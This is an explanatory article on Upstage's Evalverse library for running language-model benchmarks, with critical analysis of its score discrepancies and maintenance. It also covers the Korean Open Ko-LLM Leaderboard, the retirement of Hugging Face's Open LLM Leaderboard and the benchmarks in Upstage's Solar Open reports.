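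Upstage also ran a kind of test that the Dataverse paper lacks. It trained a model with 10 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens prepared in the old way, and another on the same number of tokens prepared in the new way. The model trained on the new data scored higher in every group of benchmarks, with the largest gains in mathematics and code. The two datasets differed in several ways, including their proportions of mathematics, code and synthetic text, so the test cannot isolate the effect of deduplication.

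## Evalverse: a library for testing models

Upstage's comparison of its old and new training data is fair only if both models were tested on every benchmark under the same conditions. That takes some care because each benchmark has its own code and settings. Kim and colleagues wrote Evalverse to run several benchmarks from one library. It covers H6 (the six tests of the original Open LLM Leaderboard), MT-Bench, EQ-Bench and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as including a certain word.

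A small experiment in the paper shows that test settings can change a model's score. MMLU prompts usually include a few solved examples before each question. SOLAR 10.7B scored 64.38 with five examples and 62.54 with one, while Mistral 7B scored 62.59 with five and 60.56 with one. With the same number of examples, SOLAR leads by about two points, but if a developer gave SOLAR one example and Mistral five, their scores would be nearly equal. Changing the software that runs the model, or storing its parameters in 8 bits instead of 16, moved the scores by only 0.14 points at most. Evalverse fixes all these settings for H6 and uses the leaderboard's number of examples.

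### From request to report

Evalverse has six parts, which the paper calls the Reporter, Evaluator, Connector, Submodule, Compute Cluster and Database. A test works as follows:

1. The user types "Request!" to the Evalverse bot in Slack, a workplace messaging service. The bot asks for the model's name on Hugging Face or its location on a local disk, and then for confirmation.
2. The Reporter, which runs the bot, passes the request to the Evaluator.
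3. The Evaluator takes the script for the chosen benchmark from the Connector and schedules the job on the Compute Cluster.
4. The cluster loads the model and the questions from the Database and runs the benchmark's own library, the Submodule.
5. The Database stores the scores, and the user gets a message that the job has finished.

Users can later type "Report!" in Slack and choose which models and benchmarks to include. The Reporter calculates averages and rankings from the stored scores and posts a table and a graph. Programmers can also start several tests without Slack, using one command that names the model and the benchmarks. They can divide the work among several graphics processors (GPUs).

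Users can request a test from Evalverse without writing code, but someone still has to install it, connect it to Slack and a cluster, and supply a paid OpenAI key, since GPT-4 grades MT-Bench. Kim and colleagues presented testing without code as an advantage over other libraries, but their comparison table lists OpenCompass, a rival, as offering it too. EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness library already covered every Evalverse test except MT-Bench.

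### Submodules and updates

Evalverse includes other groups' benchmark code as Git submodules. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, and a submodule is a link from one project to an exact version of another. When someone downloads Evalverse with the `--recursive` option, Git also downloads the linked version of each benchmark library. If a library's developers fix a mistake, Upstage can link to the new version without rewriting anything. In its announcement of 16 April 2024, Upstage promised that this would keep Evalverse up to date.

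Someone has to update the link, though, and check that the Connector's scripts still work. This is harder where Upstage has changed the outside code. Google's IFEval code had no script for running the test, so Evalverse links to a modified copy on Upstage's GitHub account. That copy doesn't include Google's later changes unless someone merges them. Upstage also modified EQ-Bench.

Updating can also make old and new scores incomparable. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* describes this problem with the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran one fixed version of lm-evaluation-harness. As the harness changed, people who used newer versions got different scores. If Upstage had updated Evalverse often, its Database would have mixed scores from different versions in the same rankings.

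### Checks against the original code

Kim and colleagues tested four models with the original code and with Evalverse:

| Model | H6 (same for both) | MT-Bench, original | MT-Bench, Evalverse | EQ-Bench, original | EQ-Bench, Evalverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAR 10.7B Instruct | 74.53 | 7.569 | 7.580 | 72.31 | 73.34 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 65.82 | 7.466 | 7.600 | 70.05 | 66.57 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 52.61 | 6.541 | 6.509 | 35.09 | 37.76 |
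| Qwen 1.5 7B Chat | 55.66 | 7.606 | 7.575 | 57.33 | 51.33 |

The H6 scores are identical, as expected when both runs use the same library and settings. However, a sample report on Kim and colleagues' project page gives Llama 2 7B Chat an H6 of 53.51, 0.9 higher than in the paper. The team may have changed the settings or the library version between the two.

Evalverse's MT-Bench scores differ from the original code's by up to 0.13, which the team attributed to randomness in GPT-4's grading. That difference is larger than sDPO's lead over DPO on the same benchmark. It is also enough to reverse the order of the top three models, from Qwen, SOLAR and Mistral with the original code to Mistral, SOLAR and Qwen with Evalverse.

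The EQ-Bench scores differ by up to six points, mainly because Evalverse used an older prompt that asks the model to revise its answers. The team planned to switch to the new version once it was stable. Qwen and Mistral scored lower with Evalverse, while Llama and SOLAR scored higher, so there is no simple way to convert between the two sets of scores. The comparison also can't confirm that Evalverse runs EQ-Bench correctly, since that would require two runs with the same prompt. The team had no original IFEval scores for comparison because of the missing script.

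Evalverse cut the time for EQ-Bench from 11.2 to 5.6 minutes on eight GPUs by dividing the work among them. The other tests took about as long as before. H6, the slowest, went from 32.3 to 31.2 minutes.

### Interpreting the scores

Kim and colleagues acknowledged that users may still need specialist knowledge to interpret the results. In their own scores, for example, Qwen 1.5 72B Chat got 29.11 on GSM8K, the mathematics test in H6, while the pretrained version got 68.69. The gap is more likely to come from how the test was scored than from chat training damaging the model's mathematics. According to Hugging Face, the leaderboard's version of GSM8K treated a colon as the end of an answer, which unfairly lowered the scores of wordy models.

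SOLAR's H6 is 7.3 points higher than this Qwen model's, and GSM8K alone accounts for 6.4 of those points. Qwen scores clearly higher on MT-Bench and EQ-Bench. Someone who asked the Slack bot for an H6 ranking would see SOLAR well above a model nearly seven times its size, and could easily conclude, wrongly, that SOLAR is better overall.

Evalverse has no real safety test. The closest is TruthfulQA, but it does not measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Hugging Face also found that some fine-tuning datasets included TruthfulQA and GSM8K, so high scores on either could be misleading.

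### Use and maintenance

Kim and colleagues planned to add tests of finance, medicine, law and retrieval (answering from documents the system looks up). The project page still listed only the original four evaluations in October 2024, as did the Evalverse documentation in May 2026.

The project page lists only Upstage's own uses of Evalverse, which are testing its Solar models and the entries on its Korean leaderboard. Upstage also opened a public page of scores, *evalverse-space*, in spring 2024. The page had 12 likes that October, and in September 2025 its newest scores were still from 17 May 2024. Upstage seems to have stopped adding to Evalverse soon after releasing it, much as it did with Dataverse.

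### The Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard

The Korean leaderboard is older than Evalverse and attracted more outside interest. Upstage and a government body, the National Information Society Agency, launched the Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard on 27 September 2023. Anyone could submit a model of up to 30 billion parameters. Sung Kim said the leaderboard would make Korean models more competitive and raise the level of research, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Upstage-NIA Launch Korean AI Performance Evaluation Platform*.

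Only one of the leaderboard's five tests went beyond translating an English test, although the newspaper reported this of the leaderboard as a whole. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard* that they translated the other four with GPT-4. They spent $80,000 on human review of three of these, but did not review the Korean HellaSwag because that would have cost another $720,000.

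Upstage kept all the questions private so that developers could not train on them. Park and colleagues checked for leaks by comparing the tests with three popular Korean training sets, using MinHash, the method Dataverse uses to find near-duplicates. The overlap was below 1% in every case. But the check relied on long shared sequences (apparently of 20 words), so it would miss a question that a model had seen in the public English original or in a different translation. Outsiders also had to trust Upstage, which makes Korean models itself, to keep the questions out of its own training data.

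Some of the tests soon became too easy to separate the best models. The top score passed 60 out of 100 within about two weeks on one test and six weeks on another. Submissions peaked in late 2023 and fell to 123 in July 2024. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard2*, attributed the decline to the gap between scores and real use. None of the original tests had required a model to write anything, and the paper showed a top-ranked model writing awkward Korean mixed with stray symbols.

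The team replaced all five tests with nine new ones, which were also private. Three of these require the model to write its answers, and scores on them had a correlation of only 0.36 with the old scores. This low correlation supports the team's complaint about the old tests but does not by itself prove that the new ones are closer to real use.

The new set includes a safety test, Ko-Harmlessness, with 10,000 multiple-choice questions. A model that can pick the safe answer from a list may still write an unsafe one. Scores on this test had a correlation of 0.81 with scores on Ko-Helpfulness, another multiple-choice test. The team took this as a sign that safe models tend to be useful too, but both scores could instead reflect general skill at multiple-choice questions.

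### The end of the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face replaced the six H6 tests in June 2024, less than three months after Upstage released Evalverse. Besides the leaked questions, Hugging Face cited errors in MMLU and said models had reached human level on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC. Of Evalverse's four evaluations, only IFEval was part of the new leaderboard.

That version was also short-lived. On 14 March 2025 the Hugging Face user burtenshaw described the leaderboard as "completed, retired, dead" and recommended several specialized ones. In reply, one user complained that independent developers no longer had a place to compare their models. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* now lists the project, which tested more than 11,000 models, as archived.

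InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* reports that Hugging Face introduced a decentralized system called Community Evals in February 2026. Each benchmark can host its own leaderboard, which collects scores from the models' pages. The old leaderboard ran every test itself in the same way. Now that scores come from many sources, readers again have to check whether the settings match, which is the problem Evalverse was meant to solve.

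### Tests in the Solar Open reports

Upstage tested Solar Open on 13 Korean and 17 English benchmarks for its January 2026 report. Of the English tests, only MMLU and IFEval remained from Evalverse's selection. The Korean tests covered finance, law and medicine, which Upstage had once planned to add to Evalverse. Solar Open beat OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in all three subjects, but scored about ten points below gpt-oss-120b's high-effort setting on Korean competition mathematics.

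The report also describes safety training for 38 categories of risk. Upstage trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests and to offer support and sources of help when someone mentions suicide. It used an iterative form of DPO in this phase, so it was still doing preference training in rounds. The results include no safety benchmark, so they do not show how well this training worked.

When Upstage released Solar Open 2 on 22 July 2026, Kim said people would see that the model was good enough for work more by using it than from its benchmark scores, as 안 (2026) reported in *업스테이지, 독파모 2차 '솔라 오픈2' 공개…"GPU 2장으로 실무형 AI 구현*. Upstage still promoted the scores, including 83.1 on a measure called K-Domain. That score equals the model's average on the Korean finance, law and medicine tests in the technical report. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini averages 82.8 on the same three tests.

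For that report, Upstage used an "internal evaluation harness", which it did not identify as Evalverse, and ran none of Evalverse's original tests. Many of the new tests involve longer tasks, such as repairing software. Upstage's own Ko-GDPval has 170 Korean office tasks from 58 occupations, and the model must produce finished documents. Solar Open 2 scored 86.8 on it, and its predecessor scored 3.4.

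Ko-GDPval is closer to the practical use that Kim emphasized, but Upstage trained Solar Open 2 in an environment that generates and grades office tasks, which may give the model an advantage on this test. Solar Open 2 leads GPT-5.4 mini by 4.6 points on the average of all nine Korean tests. Without the three tests that Upstage made, the lead is about one point.

Upstage also ran a blind comparison of answers from Solar Open 2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 835 points in Korean conversations. Solar Open 2's answer won 44.1% of the time and DeepSeek's 26.6%, and the rest were ties. Solar Open 2's lead was widest on alignment, honesty and safety, which Upstage attributed to its better grasp of Korean norms. This comparison is more relevant to safety than anything in Evalverse, but it only measures how the two models compare, so Solar Open 2 could still give harmful answers too often.
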